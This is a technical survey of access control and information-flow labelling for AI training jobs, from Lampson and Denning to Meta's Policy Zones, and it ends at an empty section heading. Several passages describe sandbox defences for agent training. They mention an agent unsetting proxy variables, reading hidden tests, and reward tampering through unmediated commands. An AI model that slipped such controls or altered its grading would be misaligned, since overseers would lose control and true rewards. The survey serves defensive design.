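# Information-flow control and least-privilege permissions for AI training jobs

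## What a training job touches and how computer systems grant access

A training job is one run of a program that trains or evaluates a machine-learning model, and the processes, storage, credentials and network access it uses. It reads large amounts of data, some of it private or licensed, and produces a file of numbers, the model's weights, which other people may later use or download. A job that trains an agent, a model that acts by calling tools, also runs commands that the model picks. Operating-system researchers have worked since the 1960s on limiting what a program may do to the data around it, and two families of their ideas are relevant to training jobs. Least privilege is the rule that a program should have only the access its task needs. Information-flow control tracks data after a program has read it and limits where the data, and anything derived from it, may go. Whether either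 can be used to specify and enforce what a training job may read and write depends first on the job's components.

### The parts of a job

Data enters through the data loader, which fetches training examples from storage and delivers them in batches. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) reports that the examples for the language model Apertus filled about 63 terabytes in roughly 2,800 files, which many processes read at once. The read rate can still be low. *Anatomy of a Data Pipeline in Deep Learning Training* (2026) measured a training job for a three-billion-parameter language model that kept busy an H100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU), while reading under 50 kibibytes per second. Checking every read would therefore probably slow training only slightly when the data is text.

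Deciding what a single read covers is harder. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, describes a pipeline in which one training sequence can contain pieces of several documents. Anyone with permission to read the file containing that sequence can read all the pieces. Each record also carries provenance information that a finer-grained rule could use, but ordinary file permissions don't use it.

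The trainer uses the examples to adjust the weights, which it keeps in GPU memory. It periodically saves the weights and its own working state as a checkpoint, from which the job can resume after a failure. On the 504-GPU cluster in *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), checkpoints passed from GPU memory to a buffer in ordinary memory and then to shared network storage. The nodes wrote 1,295 gigabytes and the storage server received the same amount, so all of it went through the operating system's write call, where the system can check permissions. In Reflection's reinforcement-learning runs, however, the servers that ran the model pulled new weights directly from the trainer's memory and relayed them to one another, so permissions on checkpoint files had no effect on those transfers.

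Logs record the job's progress and may include samples of the training text or the model's output. *Twelve quick tips for designing AI-driven HPC workflows* (2026), a guide for life scientists on shared computing clusters, lists logs, checkpoints and trained models among the places where sensitive information may end up. It also warns that a cluster's default permissions are rarely enough.

The job uses passwords and keys to open storage or start new processes. It usually fetches them from a secrets store, a service that keeps them for many programs. Code inside the job, including code that nobody on the team wrote, can then try to use them. Early in 2026, attackers published a tampered release of LiteLLM, a library for calling language models. The release sent cloud credentials and cluster secrets to the attackers (Cesarano and Monperrus, *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*,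 2026).

Training an agent adds several parts to the job. A rollout is one attempt by the model at a task, including its tool calls and their results. The tool calls run in a sandbox, an isolated container or virtual machine. A grader, which may be a program or a second model, scores the rollout and so determines the reward. A package mirror, an internal copy of public software collections, lets the model install libraries without reaching the open internet. Sandboxes are numerous and short-lived. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Sandman* that Amazon's sandbox service created 3.1 million of them for 122 training runs in two weeks. *Sandman* treats the trainer, the graders and the cluster's control software as trusted, and the code the model writes as untrusted.

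DeepSeek divides its network in a similar way. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang et al., 2026) describes GPU servers that run the training code and sandboxes that run the model's commands. The only permitted path between them is a gateway that handles every request to a sandbox. Rules on egress, the traffic leaving a sandbox, determine what else the model's commands can reach. One example in the paper allows access to PyPI, the public collection of Python packages, but blocks NPM, its counterpart for JavaScript.

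The number of these parts depends on the kind of job. Pretraining builds a model from scratch on a very large body of text. It requires a lot of hardware (Reflection used 6,144 GPUs for 21.9 days), but its access needs are simple because the list of inputs is fixed before the job starts and the model issues no commands. Fine-tuning continues training existing weights on a smaller, often more sensitive dataset, so the weights are an input as well as an output.

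Reinforcement learning with tools generates much of its training material during the run. Reflection's main run of this kind used about 10,500 GPUs and produced over 100 million rollouts in about four weeks, with roughly four to five GPUs running the model for each one training it. Evaluation takes nearly the same path as a rollout, as Huang and colleagues note, except that the results are used to measure the model and not to change it. An evaluation run therefore does not need to write weights, but it does need test material that a training run should not have access to. At Reflection, both kinds of run use the same sandbox service.

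### Two example jobs

Two invented jobs will serve as test cases. Job A fine-tunes an existing language model into a spam filter for an email provider. The training data consists of public text, customers' messages that the company has promised to keep confidential, and news articles licensed under a contract that limits their use. The model issues no commands during training.

Job B trains a coding agent by reinforcement learning. Each task consists of a problem description, a code repository and a program that checks the answer, as in *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). The model works on a copy of the repository in a sandbox and may install packages from a mirror. When the model stops, the trainer copies out the patch, which is the set of changes the model made to the code. The grader applies the patch to a fresh copy of the repository in a separate sandbox and runs hidden tests,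 which the model is not supposed to see. The reward is 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail.

| Part | Must read | Must write | Must reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | Starting weights, public text, customer messages, licensed articles | Checkpoints, logs, finished filter | Storage; package mirror during setup |
| Job B: trainer and model servers | Weights, task descriptions, rollouts, patches, rewards | Weights, checkpoints, logs | Storage, sandbox gateway, grader |
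| Job B: sandbox for a rollout | Task description, its copy of the repository | Its copy of the repository | Package mirror |
| Job B: grader | Patch, fresh copy of the repository, hidden tests | Reward | The trainer |

### Subjects, objects and rights

The standard way to write down such needs in computer science is a table now called the access matrix, which Lampson (1971) set out in *Protection*. Each row belongs to a subject (Lampson's word is "domain"), which is something that acts, such as a running program. Each column belongs to an object, which is something that needs protection, such as a file. The cell A[s, o] contains the rights that subject s has over object o, and the system carries out an operation only if the matching right is in the cell. In job B, the grader's cell for the hidden tests contains "read", and the rollout sandbox's cell for them is empty.

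How well the rows limit access depends on how finely they divide the job. If an administrator gives job B a single row, as happens when all its processes run under one account, that row must include the right to read the hidden tests because the grader needs it, so the sandbox gets that right too.

Most cells in a real matrix are empty, so systems rarely store it whole. They can store it by column, keeping with each object a list of the subjects that may use it, called an access control list. The list for the hidden tests would include the grader and whoever maintains the tests. It shows directly who can read them, and removing a name withdraws that access. Systems can also store the matrix by row, keeping with each subject a list of the objects it may use. Lampson calls an entry in this list a capability. The list for the sandbox shows what is exposed if the model's code does something unexpected.

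The matrix also changes over time, so it needs rules about who may edit it. In Lampson's scheme, a subject with the "owner" right over an object may add rights anywhere in that object's column. Other subjects may pass on a right only if it carries a copy flag. Lampson explains that without this restriction, nobody could stop an untested program from giving away access to whatever it had received. A review of who can read a file therefore also has to cover who can change those permissions.

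Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), call a control discretionary if the creator of an object may decide who else gets access. A researcher who opens a dataset folder to a colleague is using discretionary control. A nondiscretionary control is one that the system imposes and the creator cannot lift, such as a rule that no file from one department may be opened to anyone outside it. When both apply to the same file, a request succeeds only if both allow it. DeepSeek's platform has elements of both, since a project may choose which rights to delegate to subprojects but cannot grant a right that it does not hold.

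Saltzer and Schroeder wanted imposed rules mainly because of borrowed programs. A manager who runs software from an outside supplier has to let it read the data it works on, and cannot be sure it won't copy that data illicitly. Training jobs consist mostly of borrowed programs. Cesarano and Monperrus found that 48 open-source projects typical of an AI system together depend on 11,508 packages, which is more code than any team reads before starting a run.

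The distinction matters in a sandbox, where the model's commands often run with full administrative rights. Environment variables are a common way to route the sandbox's traffic through a package proxy, a server that fetches packages on the sandbox's behalf. The model can see and unset these variables, so *Arctic-SWE* (2026) enforces the restriction in the network layer. Du and colleagues leave network rules to a separate privileged component that the agent cannot modify. DeepSeek uses AppArmor, a part of the Linux kernel that enforces file and socket rules on programs. These rules apply to the agent's processes even when they run as the administrator inside the sandbox.

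### Least privilege

The matrix records a subject's rights but doesn't determine which ones it should have. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They reasoned that an accident or error could then damage only what the program could reach, and that there would be fewer programs to examine after a misuse.

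Two of their other principles make this one workable. Fail-safe defaults means the system refuses access unless a rule permits it, so a forgotten case ends in a refusal, which somebody soon notices. Complete mediation means the system checks every access to every object, including during startup and recovery.

Current sandbox services recognisably apply these principles. Sandman's account can create and delete sandboxes in its own area of the cluster but cannot create network rules, and the sandboxes themselves have no credentials for the cluster. In *Avalon-M1* (2026), each sandbox has an ordered list of rules on the host, path and method of a web request, and the proxy refuses any request that no rule permits. Because setup may need broad network access, the environment can switch to a narrower list before the agent's first command. The switch finishes only after every connection opened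 under the old list has closed, since a download begun during setup could otherwise continue under rules that no longer allow it.

Reading a policy does not show whether the system enforces it. In a live check by Yan and colleagues, all six sandboxes labelled as having no outbound access reached the internet, because only a modified version of the service installed the block. The service now rejects the label unless it also installs the rules. Another check found a gap in mediation, where sandboxes whose outgoing traffic was blocked still accepted commands from an unrelated program elsewhere on the cluster. In a grading sandbox, such commands could have changed the reward.

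Granting too few rights also does harm. When Yan and colleagues cut off outbound traffic, 11 of 500 reference patches (known correct solutions to a standard set of coding tasks) received a different verdict. In job B, such a change would enter training as a wrong reward. Testing is therefore needed to find out which rights are necessary, and how hard this is differs between the two jobs. Job A's needs can be listed before it starts. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues argue in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) that the right set of privileges for an agent is known only once someone has specified the task.

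### After the read

All of these checks take place at the moment of access. Saltzer and Schroeder gave the example of a taxpayer whose adviser needs to see income figures but should not pass them to a firm that compiles mailing lists. A rule about who may open the file cannot express that restriction, because the adviser is allowed to open it. Job A is likewise allowed to read customer messages and write weights, and no check fails if the weights or a log end up containing part of a message. *Expertise capture in workplace AI* (2026) follows a worker's correction as it becomes a log entry, then part of a dataset, then part of a tuned model and of a second model trained from the first; a rule to delete logs after ninety days has little effect on a model tuned on them in week two. An auditor cannot tell what a model has retained just by reading its weights, because, as Cesarano and Monperrus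 point out, inspection alone does not reveal how a trained model behaves.

One response is to check the intended use before the job begins. According to *Our Approach to Protecting AI Training Data* (Muya, Novak and colleagues, 2025), Google uses attributes attached to the data to check it against company policies when someone configures a training job. This can keep licensed articles out of a job whose purpose the contract forbids. It doesn't determine who may use the finished model or for what. Labels that stay with derived data are meant to cover that. Under the strict rule in *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025), a person may use a fine-tuned model only if authorised to read every document in its training data. No customer could then use the spam filter from job A, because no customer may read the other customers' messages.

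## Labels on data and the rule that they follow it

A permission protects one object, but the same information often exists in several. AWS's *Cached data access control* gives an example from SageMaker, Amazon's service for running training jobs. An administrator can stop a user from requesting a job's description, but the user may still find the same details in logs, metrics, search results or cached pipeline steps, because each has its own permissions. Information-flow control attaches the restriction to the information instead. Each piece of data carries a label, and anything a program computes from it gets a label at least as strict.

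### Denning's lattice

Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, put this rule into mathematical form. The model has a finite set of labels, which Denning calls security classes. For two labels A and B, A → B means that information labelled A may flow into a place labelled B. The join, A ⊕ B, is the label for anything computed from data labelled A together with data labelled B. If a program computes a value from inputs a₁ to aₙ and stores it in b, the flow is secure only if

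label(a₁) ⊕ … ⊕ label(aₙ) → label(b).

Denning derived the properties of the arrow from consistency. If A → B and B → C, then A → C must hold, because otherwise a program could move data from A to C in two steps but not in one. A → A always holds, since leaving data where it is changes nothing. Two different labels cannot each flow into the other, because one of them would be redundant. Public information has the lowest label and may flow anywhere.

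The join must meet two conditions. First, A and B must both be able to flow into A ⊕ B, so a result is at least as restricted as each of its sources. Second, if A and B may each flow into some label C, then A ⊕ B may too, so a result is no more restricted than its sources require. A set of labels with all these properties is a lattice. Because of the second condition, an organisation cannot use the lattice to let a team receive two datasets separately but deny it results computed from both.

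For training data, the most convenient lattice uses sets of categories. Denning's example is a database of medical, financial and criminal records. Medical information may flow only into places whose label includes "medical", and information that combines medical and financial records may flow only into places whose label includes both. A → B means that A is a subset of B, and the join is the union of the two sets. The number of possible labels doubles with each new category, but organisations use few of them. *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, 1993) describes a lattice drawn from military practice, with four secrecy levels and eight categories, that uses only 21 of its 1,024 possible labels.

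### Secrecy and integrity

To apply the rule, a system has to determine which of a program's inputs affect which of its outputs. Sandhu argues that when it can't, it must treat everything the program writes as if it depended on everything the program reads.

The Bell-LaPadula model, developed in the early 1970s for military secrecy, gives each process a label P. The process may read an object a only if label(a) → P, and write an object b only if P → label(b). Information can therefore pass from a to b only if label(a) → label(b), whatever the code does in between. As a result, a process with access to secret files cannot write to a public one, even when the text it would write is harmless. The model assumes the worst case, that anything a process writes may reveal anything it has read. This is a reasonable assumption for a trainer, because each update to the weights can depend on every example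 in the batch and, through the earlier weights, on every batch before it.

The Biba model reverses these rules to protect integrity, the degree to which a system may trust data. In its strict version, a process may read only objects at least as trustworthy as itself and write only objects no more trustworthy than itself, so doubtful data cannot reach the more trustworthy objects that other programs rely on. A milder version lets the process read anything but lowers its integrity level to that of the least trustworthy object it has read. The process may then lose the right to write files it needs and cannot regain it until it restarts.

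In job A, the public text has low integrity because strangers wrote it. The strict version would stop a highly trusted trainer from reading it. Under the milder version, the trainer could read the text, but the spam filter would inherit its low integrity, and a mail system that loads only trusted components would not load the filter until someone had tested it and vouched for it. This testing and vouching is the integrity counterpart of declassification.

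### Explicit and implicit flows

In Denning's terms, an explicit flow occurs when a program copies a value or computes with it. An implicit flow occurs when a value determines whether another operation runs. Denning's example is "if a = 0 then b := 0", where b starts with a value other than 0. Anyone who later sees b can tell whether a was 0, even if the assignment never ran.

Implicit flows can leak secrets if the system updates a variable's label only when the program assigns to it. Denning demonstrates this with a short program by Fenton. Variables b and c start as false, with public labels, and a is secret. If a is false, the program sets c to true. Then, if c is false, it sets b to true. When a is true, the program never assigns to c, so c stays false and public. The second test then reads only a public variable, so b becomes true and keeps its public label. When a is false, c becomes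 true and takes on a's label, but b stays false and public. In both cases b ends up equal to a with a public label. Denning's solution has the compiler find every variable that a branch could change and raise its label whether or not the branch runs.

Data preparation has flows of the same kind. Suppose the team behind job A removes from the public text any passage that also occurs in a customer's message, so that the filter doesn't see it twice. The cleaned file contains only public text, but the messages determine which passages are missing, and someone with the original text could find those passages by comparing the two. The cleaned file therefore needs the messages' label. A system must control both implicit and explicit flows to achieve noninterference, the property that data a user may not see has no effect on what that user observes.

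Checking for violations while a program runs can itself leak information. If the program attempts a forbidden write only when a secret has a certain value, its owner can learn the secret from the error log. Checking the program before it starts avoids this leak and adds no overhead during the run. However, Denning notes that such a check covers only the flows specified in the program text and misses others, such as those caused by an access past the end of an array.

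### The label on job A's model

Job A needs two categories, M for customers' messages and N for licensed news articles. The public text and the starting weights have the empty label {}, assuming that the weights are themselves public. The label of the trained model is then

{} ⊕ {} ⊕ {M} ⊕ {N} = {M, N}.

Under Bell-LaPadula, the checkpoints and logs have the same label because the same process writes them. The model may flow only to places whose label includes both categories.

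| Use | Label of the destination | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Load the filter in a mail server approved for messages and covered by the news licence | {M, N} | Allowed |
| Give the weights to a news-search team that has the licence but may not see messages | {N} | Blocked |
| Send training logs to an outside monitoring service | {} | Blocked |
| Publish the weights | {} | Blocked |
| Tell an outside sender that the filter rejected a message | {} | Blocked |

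In the last row, the filter's verdict inherits {M, N} because it is computed from the weights. The mail server therefore cannot act on it in any way visible to outsiders unless someone authorised removes the label. No amount of further training on public text removes the label, because a model that starts from weights labelled {M, N} keeps both categories.

The team can reduce the model's label by leaving out a source. Without the news articles, the label is {M}. The order in which the job reads the data can matter too. In some systems, such as ADEPT-50, a time-sharing system of the 1960s, a process starts with a low label that rises as it opens files. In such a system, a checkpoint saved before the job reads its first message would stay public. This does not work if the data loader mixes all three sources from the first batch.

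### Labels with owners

The lattice in the table doesn't record who may loosen a label. *A Decentralized Model for Information Flow Control* (Myers and Liskov, 1997) adds owners to labels. Each label lists the owners whose data went into a value and the readers each owner allows. Under the label {o₁: r₁, r₂; o₂: r₂, r₃}, only r₂ may receive the data, because only r₂ is on both owners' lists. The join of two labels keeps every owner. If an owner appears in both labels, the join keeps only the readers on both of that owner's lists. Code that runs with an owner's authority may add readers to that owner's list but may not change any other owner's list.

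With two customers c₁ and c₂, a publisher P and the email provider E, the label on job A's model becomes

{c₁: c₁, E; c₂: c₂, E; P: P, E}.

E is the only reader on all three lists. The provider may use the model but cannot release it, because the provider owns none of the data. If the publisher agrees to open the articles to everyone, only the publisher's part of the label changes.

A real provider has millions of customers and can't ask each of them to edit a label. Myers and Liskov solve a similar problem in their example of a medical study. Patients give their authority to one small program, the data extractor, which delivers an abridged version of their records and replaces their policy with one that the researchers control. The patients must trust the extractor but not the statistics package that analyses the records. The researchers then remove their own restriction and publish the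 results. Myers and Liskov consider this acceptable as long as the study has enough patients that nobody can extract information about an individual. The label system ensures that whoever makes this judgement has the authority to do so, but it does not test whether the study is large enough.

Their labels apply to variables in a program, and a compiler can check most of the flows. Later operating systems, such as Flume, put decentralised labels on whole processes and files, which suits code that nobody has annotated. When a message between two Flume processes fails, the sender is not notified, because the notice would itself carry information. In *Airavat* (2010), Roy, Setty and colleagues judged that such systems offered far more flexible policies than ordinary Linux security but existed only as prototypes.

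### Policy Zones at Meta

Meta has since deployed information-flow control on a very large scale. Its system, Policy Zones, enforces purpose limitation, the data-protection principle that an organisation may use data only for the purposes it has stated. Meta describes how the system works in the data warehouse that supplies its analytics and AI training. Before Policy Zones, engineers relied on access control lists, so they had to store data for different purposes in separate datasets and audit those datasets repeatedly. Meta's example is information about messages sent through apps such as Messenger, including their delivery times and status. It excludes the messages' contents, so it is less sensitive than the data in job A, although Meta also uses it to train spam filters.

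Engineers label data where it enters the system. When an engineer configures a logger, the code that records events from an app, they attach the label MESSAGING_DATA to it. The label is only a name, and a central configuration lists the purposes it allows. Separate controls determine who may create the label, attach it to a dataset or remove it. The logger writes to a channel in Meta's message queue, and Policy Zones verifies that the channel has the same label. The data then moves into dated tables in the warehouse.

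Suppose an engineer schedules a daily query that reads the table message_metadata, counts the messages each user sent and writes the counts to messages_sent. A parser intercepts the SQL query and converts it into a tree of inputs, outputs and transformations. It passes this information to the Policy Evaluation Service, which checks the flow by collecting the purpose limits from all the source tables and comparing each one with the query's purpose. The service can also require that the source tables' labels appear on the destination, or that the program has checked users' consent. If messages_sent lacks the right label, the engineer gets an error message with possible fixes.

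The result of the check then has to reach the Warehouse Permission Service, which controls access to the tables. This service used to receive isolated requests, such as to read table A under one identity or write table B under another, and could not connect them. Now the evaluation service issues a token with cryptographically signed information about the flow. The machines that run the query forward the token with each access, and the permission service uses it to decide whether to allow the access based on the whole flow. The token is signed because it passes through the client and the compute engines, which could otherwise forge an approval.

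According to Meta, Policy Zones controls access to millions of datasets and analyses tens of millions of data flows a day, from hundreds of thousands of different queries. A single flow may involve hundreds of policy requirements. The system checks user consent trillions of times an hour, and the streaming systems it covers carry several petabytes an hour. These figures show that a company can apply Denning's rule to an existing warehouse of this size, but not how many forbidden flows the checks miss.

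### Extending the check to training

Meta connects training jobs to the same service through model types, which are configuration entries that state a model's business purpose. The type messaging_spam_filter, for example, has the label MESSAGING_DATA. A training workflow that reads a dataset takes on the dataset's label and writes that label to everything it produces, including temporary tables and the model itself. A later workflow that loads the stored model to continue training reads it through the same interfaces, so the label can follow the weights into the next model. Engineers may override an inferred label, but the system still ties every access to a model type and checks that the outputs have the corresponding label.

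Job A would be harder than Meta's example because it has two restricted sources. Meta writes that a workflow takes "the first annotation" it retrieves and that automatic inference applies only when there are no conflicts. Taken literally, this rule is weaker than the join, which would put both labels on the model. If job A kept only the label for messages, its output would no longer carry the terms of the news licence.

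The check takes place at the control plane, the part of a system that sets up and authorises work, rather than at each record. Meta compares this to checking a SQL statement instead of every row it touches. The number of checks therefore grows with the number of jobs and datasets, not the number of training examples. In an earlier engineering post, Meta reports that flow checking at first added prohibitive overhead in its busiest systems, and that several rounds of redesign made it ten times more efficient.

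This works best for SQL, because a query specifies what it reads and writes. Training workflows are Python scripts that may include engineers' own code. The control plane can detect which datasets a script loads and saves, but not what happens in between, so it must label the output as if every input had affected it. That is safe only while all output goes through the interfaces that Policy Zones covers. If a script sent examples over its own network connection, the flow check would miss them, so the job would also need egress rules.

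Meta has had the same difficulty elsewhere in the warehouse with steps written in a general-purpose programming language, which it calls opaque operators. It places checks at the low-level calls that read and write data, and logs the reads to match them with later writes. Where this is not yet possible, it still keeps the data in separate stores.

The check also applies to whole tables, not individual rows. If a table contains records from people who agreed to AI training and people who did not, all the records get the same result. The program that processes the records has to filter them by consent, and the evaluation service can only require that it has done so. Meta's labels can also apply to columns or rows, but the training check does not read examples individually.

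### Google's two levels of checking

Muya and colleagues describe a check that Google runs when a training job is configured. It examines the whole graph of the planned run: the datasets, their attributes and the planned processing. The check works only if the training system declares all its inputs and outputs in advance. Google handles rows with a separate filter, which compares each object's attributes with the rules during the run and drops the objects that the job may not use.

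Muya and colleagues prefer to settle as much as possible before a run starts because training a large model is expensive and hard to repeat exactly. If the filter removes most of a dataset during the run, the company has paid for hardware to train on the little that remains. Estimating beforehand how much data will remain lets the team decide whether it is worth training on.

How detailed the labels should be depends on the kind of job. With labels on whole files, one record that contains a location forces the system to treat the entire file as location data. Labels on rows avoid that but require more storage and many more policy evaluations. Pretraining involves few people and a small number of very large datasets, so Muya and colleagues consider labels on datasets sufficient there. Fine-tuning jobs such as Job A, where researchers mix examples from many sources, need labels on rows that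 survive each processing step. Google's attributes also distinguish training data from evaluation data at both levels, so a policy can stop a training job from reading the data that will later be used to evaluate its model.

When an attribute is missing, the system must either allow the use or block it. Muya and colleagues recommend blocking when the attribute concerns legal compliance, and accept a default value for some others. Job A can easily meet the requirement to declare inputs. Job B could declare where it will store its rollouts but not what they will contain, so an attribute assigned in advance would have to cover anything that the model's commands might produce.

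### What failed in early versions

Much of the difficulty at Meta came from how people used the labels, not from the lattice. The first annotation interface was so complex that engineers struggled to use it correctly, and some of their work had to be cleaned up later. Meta had focused on making the technology correct before it built tools. It now has tools that trace where data goes from a given source and simulate the effect of a new label before enforcement starts, because a new label can break production systems. The tools suspend enforcement for flows that would fail, which leaves gaps in the protection until engineers have worked through them. Meeting a complex requirement may involve hundreds or thousands of engineers.

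Another early design put the rules for different requirements into one large annotation. When a program combined data subject to several requirements, the annotations conflicted in ways that engineers found hard to resolve. Meta separated the labels from the rules and gave each requirement its own rules. *Purpose Limitation with Policy Zones* (Marsala, 2025) lists using one policy for all privacy requirements among three early approaches that Meta had to redesign. The other two were passing policies automatically from service to service through the whole stack and running the checks for every data store at a single point on the server side. All three had seemed sound and had let engineers build the system faster.

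The single checkpoint failed even though Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation seems to favour it. A plausible explanation is that a storage server can identify who is requesting data, but often not why they want it or where it will end up. Policy Zones now supplies that context through the signed token.

### Label creep and reclassification

Denning's rule can add restrictions to derived data but never remove them, so labels spread in a large company, where most datasets derive from other datasets. This problem is usually called label creep. Meta reports that, by default, even an incidental read of restricted data makes every derived dataset restricted, including those that contain nothing sensitive. Coarse labels make this worse, and *Policy Zones* (Waye, 2025) lists handling different data granularities to avoid label creep among the system's main design challenges. Automatic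 tracking at Google has a related fault. Muya and colleagues report that on systems shared by many users, sensors that record reads and writes can produce a graph with too many connections, which people then correct by declaring what a process was for.

Meta's remedy is what it calls reclassification, an authorised stop to the spread of a label. In the simplest case, the program reads a restricted table but doesn't use the restricted part. In other cases, a transformation makes the data less sensitive. Each label has its own rules, which may rely on another privacy system, a mathematical technique such as differential privacy, or regular expert review. Sandhu considers a similar hypothetical policy, which gives sensitive information a high label and the rest a low one. Information may flow from the high label to the label of a sanitising process, and from there to the low label, but not directly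 from high to low. This breaks the lattice's rule that permitted flows can be chained, so designers treat it as an exception.

Meta came to depend on reclassification more than it had planned. Its first policy language could express complex conditions, which made most exceptions unnecessary, but engineers could not understand why the system had blocked a flow. Meta replaced it with flat labels that have no hierarchy and moved the complicated cases into the reclassification system. This made the flow check easier to understand but less informative, because a dataset without the MESSAGING_DATA label may still derive from messages. Its safety then depends on the person or process that approved removing the label.

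Google allows some processing steps to remove attributes without a manual review each time. An anonymisation system, for example, deletes the attribute "user data" before it writes its output. The output's label is therefore only as reliable as the anonymisation.

Airavat made removing a label depend on a mathematical condition, fifteen years before Meta and Google published these accounts. Roy and colleagues built it on MapReduce, a framework in which programs called mappers process records separately and reducers combine the results. They assumed that the user who supplied the mapper might be malicious. SELinux, a mandatory access control system for Linux, stopped the mapper from using the network or writing files, which an unrestricted Python script can do. The mapper could therefore send output only through pipes to the trusted framework.

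In Airavat, a computation's result received the labels of all its inputs. Roy and colleagues recognised that this would make most results unusable, because only someone with access to every input could read them. Each data provider could therefore set a flag that let Airavat remove the provider's label, but only if the computation was differentially private. This means that adding or removing any one record would barely change the probability of any result.

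Access rules alone would not have been enough, as the Airavat paper illustrates with a shop's sales records. A mapper that should count orders could instead report one million if a certain customer appears in the data and zero if not. The total would then reveal whether the customer is in the data, even though the mapper opened no forbidden file. Airavat therefore required the user to declare the range of the mapper's output in advance, for instance 0 to 25 orders. It replaced any value outside the range with one inside it, and added enough random noise to the total to hide a difference of 25.

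With the protection on, a text classifier of a kind often used for spam filtering took 32 percent longer to train than on ordinary MapReduce, a moderate slowdown. The restrictions on the code were more severe. Users had to choose their reducers from a small trusted set, and a mapper could not carry information from one record to the next, which rules out an ordinary training script that updates its weights batch by batch. The prototype also removed labels only when every provider had set the flag. If job A had run on it with the customers' consent but without the publisher's, the filter would have kept all its restrictions.

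## Keeping restricted data apart inside a trained model

Denning's rule gives job A's entire spam filter one label, {M, N}, where M stands for customers' messages and N for licensed news. If each source could affect only certain parts of a model, those parts could have different labels, and each user's answers could be computed using only the parts that user is permitted to use. Several research groups have built models like this. Others have trained or steered ordinary models to withhold what a user may not know. Only the first approach is designed to provide noninterference, which means that restricted data has no effect on the answers given to users who aren't permitted to see it.

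### A definition for programs and one for trained models

Goguen and Meseguer defined noninterference in 1982 for ordinary computer systems. Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues (2023), in *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture*, restate the definition for a program whose memory has a low part, which the user may see, and a high part, which the user may not. Suppose the program runs once from state D₁ and once from state D₁′, and ends in D₂ and D₂′. It satisfies noninterference if, whatever the high parts contain,

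low(D₁) = low(D₁′) implies low(D₂) = low(D₂′).

Unlike Denning's arrows, which restrict every step of a computation, this definition restricts only what the user can observe at the end, so it can also apply to a system with no internal labels.

Training is random, since it shuffles its data and often starts from random values, so two runs on identical data can produce different models. Wutschitz, Köpf and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Privacy in Machine Learning Pipelines from an Information Flow Control Perspective*, therefore compare probabilities. Each item d in a dataset D has a label ℓ(d), the set of users who may read it. For a group of users U, D_U is the part of D that every member of U may read. Let f(x, D, U) be the system's output when group U submits the query x. The system satisfies noninterference if, for every group U, query x, pair of datasets D and D′, and set of outputs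 S,

D_U = D′_U implies Pr[f(x, D, U) ∈ S] = Pr[f(x, D′, U) ∈ S].

Adding a person to a group can shrink D_U but never enlarge it. If Alice may read a document and Charlie may not, a writing assistant helping them write a joint text must behave as if the document did not exist. The version by Tiwari and colleagues also covers where the output stops, so restricted data must not affect an answer's length.

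Ordinary training on job A's data fails this test. Take two datasets that differ only in one message to customer c₁, and let customer c₂ ask the filter about a new email. Because c₂ may not read the message, c₂'s permitted data is the same in both cases and the probabilities must be equal. But each training step computes

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η · g(wₜ, Bₜ),

where wₜ is the list of weights, Bₜ the current batch of examples, g the gradient (the direction in which the error on the batch grows fastest) and η the step size. If the message is in Bₜ, it can affect every weight from that step on. If c₂'s email then gets a spam score of 0.931 instead of 0.930, the filter has violated noninterference. Wutschitz and colleagues therefore count opening such a model to more users as declassification, a deliberate loosening of its label. Differential privacy, which limits the influence of each person's data, would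 meet the definition only at its strictest setting, where the model learns nothing from the restricted data.

### One model for each group of readers

The simplest remedy is to train a separate model for each group U using only D_U, so that nothing outside D_U can affect that model's answers.

Wutschitz and colleagues tested this with OpenAI's language model GPT-3, treating scientific articles as private documents belonging to their authors. One collection contained 39,708 journal articles, and the other contained preprints recent enough that GPT-3 had probably not been trained on them. The researchers gave the model the first part of an abstract and measured how well it predicted the rest using perplexity, which is lower when the model gives the actual text a higher probability. A model that gives every correct token (a word or piece of a word) a probability of one in ten has a perplexity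 of 10. The table shows the results for 50 abstracts when the model received the first tenth of each.

| Model | Journal articles | Preprints |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 without private data | 10.6 | 12.4 |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on all the articles | 10.4 | 14.1 |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned separately for each group of authors | 8.50 | 10.6 |
| GPT-3 with retrieval from the same authors' articles | 8.42 | 8.45 |

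The last two rows look better than they should because the authors' documents included the body of the article whose abstract the model was predicting. When Wutschitz and colleagues left that article out, retrieval reached 9.71 and 10.6 on the full test sets, against 10.9 and 12.6 without private data. The gain is smaller, but this test is closer to the situation of someone writing about something new.

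Training a separate model for each set of permissions is too expensive for most organisations. If users may have access to any combination of m datasets, there are up to 2ᵐ such sets. Few of them would occur in practice, but each new one requires another training run.

### Retrieval under the reader's permissions

The second design trains one model only on public text. For each query, it searches the documents in D_U and adds the most relevant passages to the prompt. The output depends only on the query, the public weights and D_U, so the system satisfies noninterference.

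The system has to check permissions before it searches. If it picked the ten best matches from the whole collection and then removed those the user may not read, a user who received only six passages would learn that four restricted passages matched the query.

Retrieval makes it easy to change permissions, because an edit to a document's label takes effect at the next query. It also narrows the sources of an answer to a few documents, so a user can check whether a colleague is allowed to read them before sending the answer. Wutschitz and colleagues warn that the same flexibility lets an attacker quietly give the victim access to a document containing false information. Checks on training data would not catch this, since the document never enters training. The researchers suggest integrity labels, so that users can restrict retrieval to documents they trust.

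Wutschitz and colleagues conclude that retrieval is the best of the designs they compared. But their experiment is a weak test of this, because fine-tuning on all the articles barely improved GPT-3 on the journal articles and made it worse on the preprints. Fine-tuning helps much more on other text. When Tiwari and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller model GPT-2 on comments from 50 Reddit forums, its average perplexity fell from 55.5 to 29.8.

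They also argue that a prompt can hold only a limited amount of new information, and that fine-tuning is better at changing a model's style or teaching it the terms of a field. Some models, such as image classifiers, have no obvious way to use retrieved examples. Job A could retrieve a customer's own earlier messages, but it would have to learn what spam generally looks like from public text.

### One expert for each security domain

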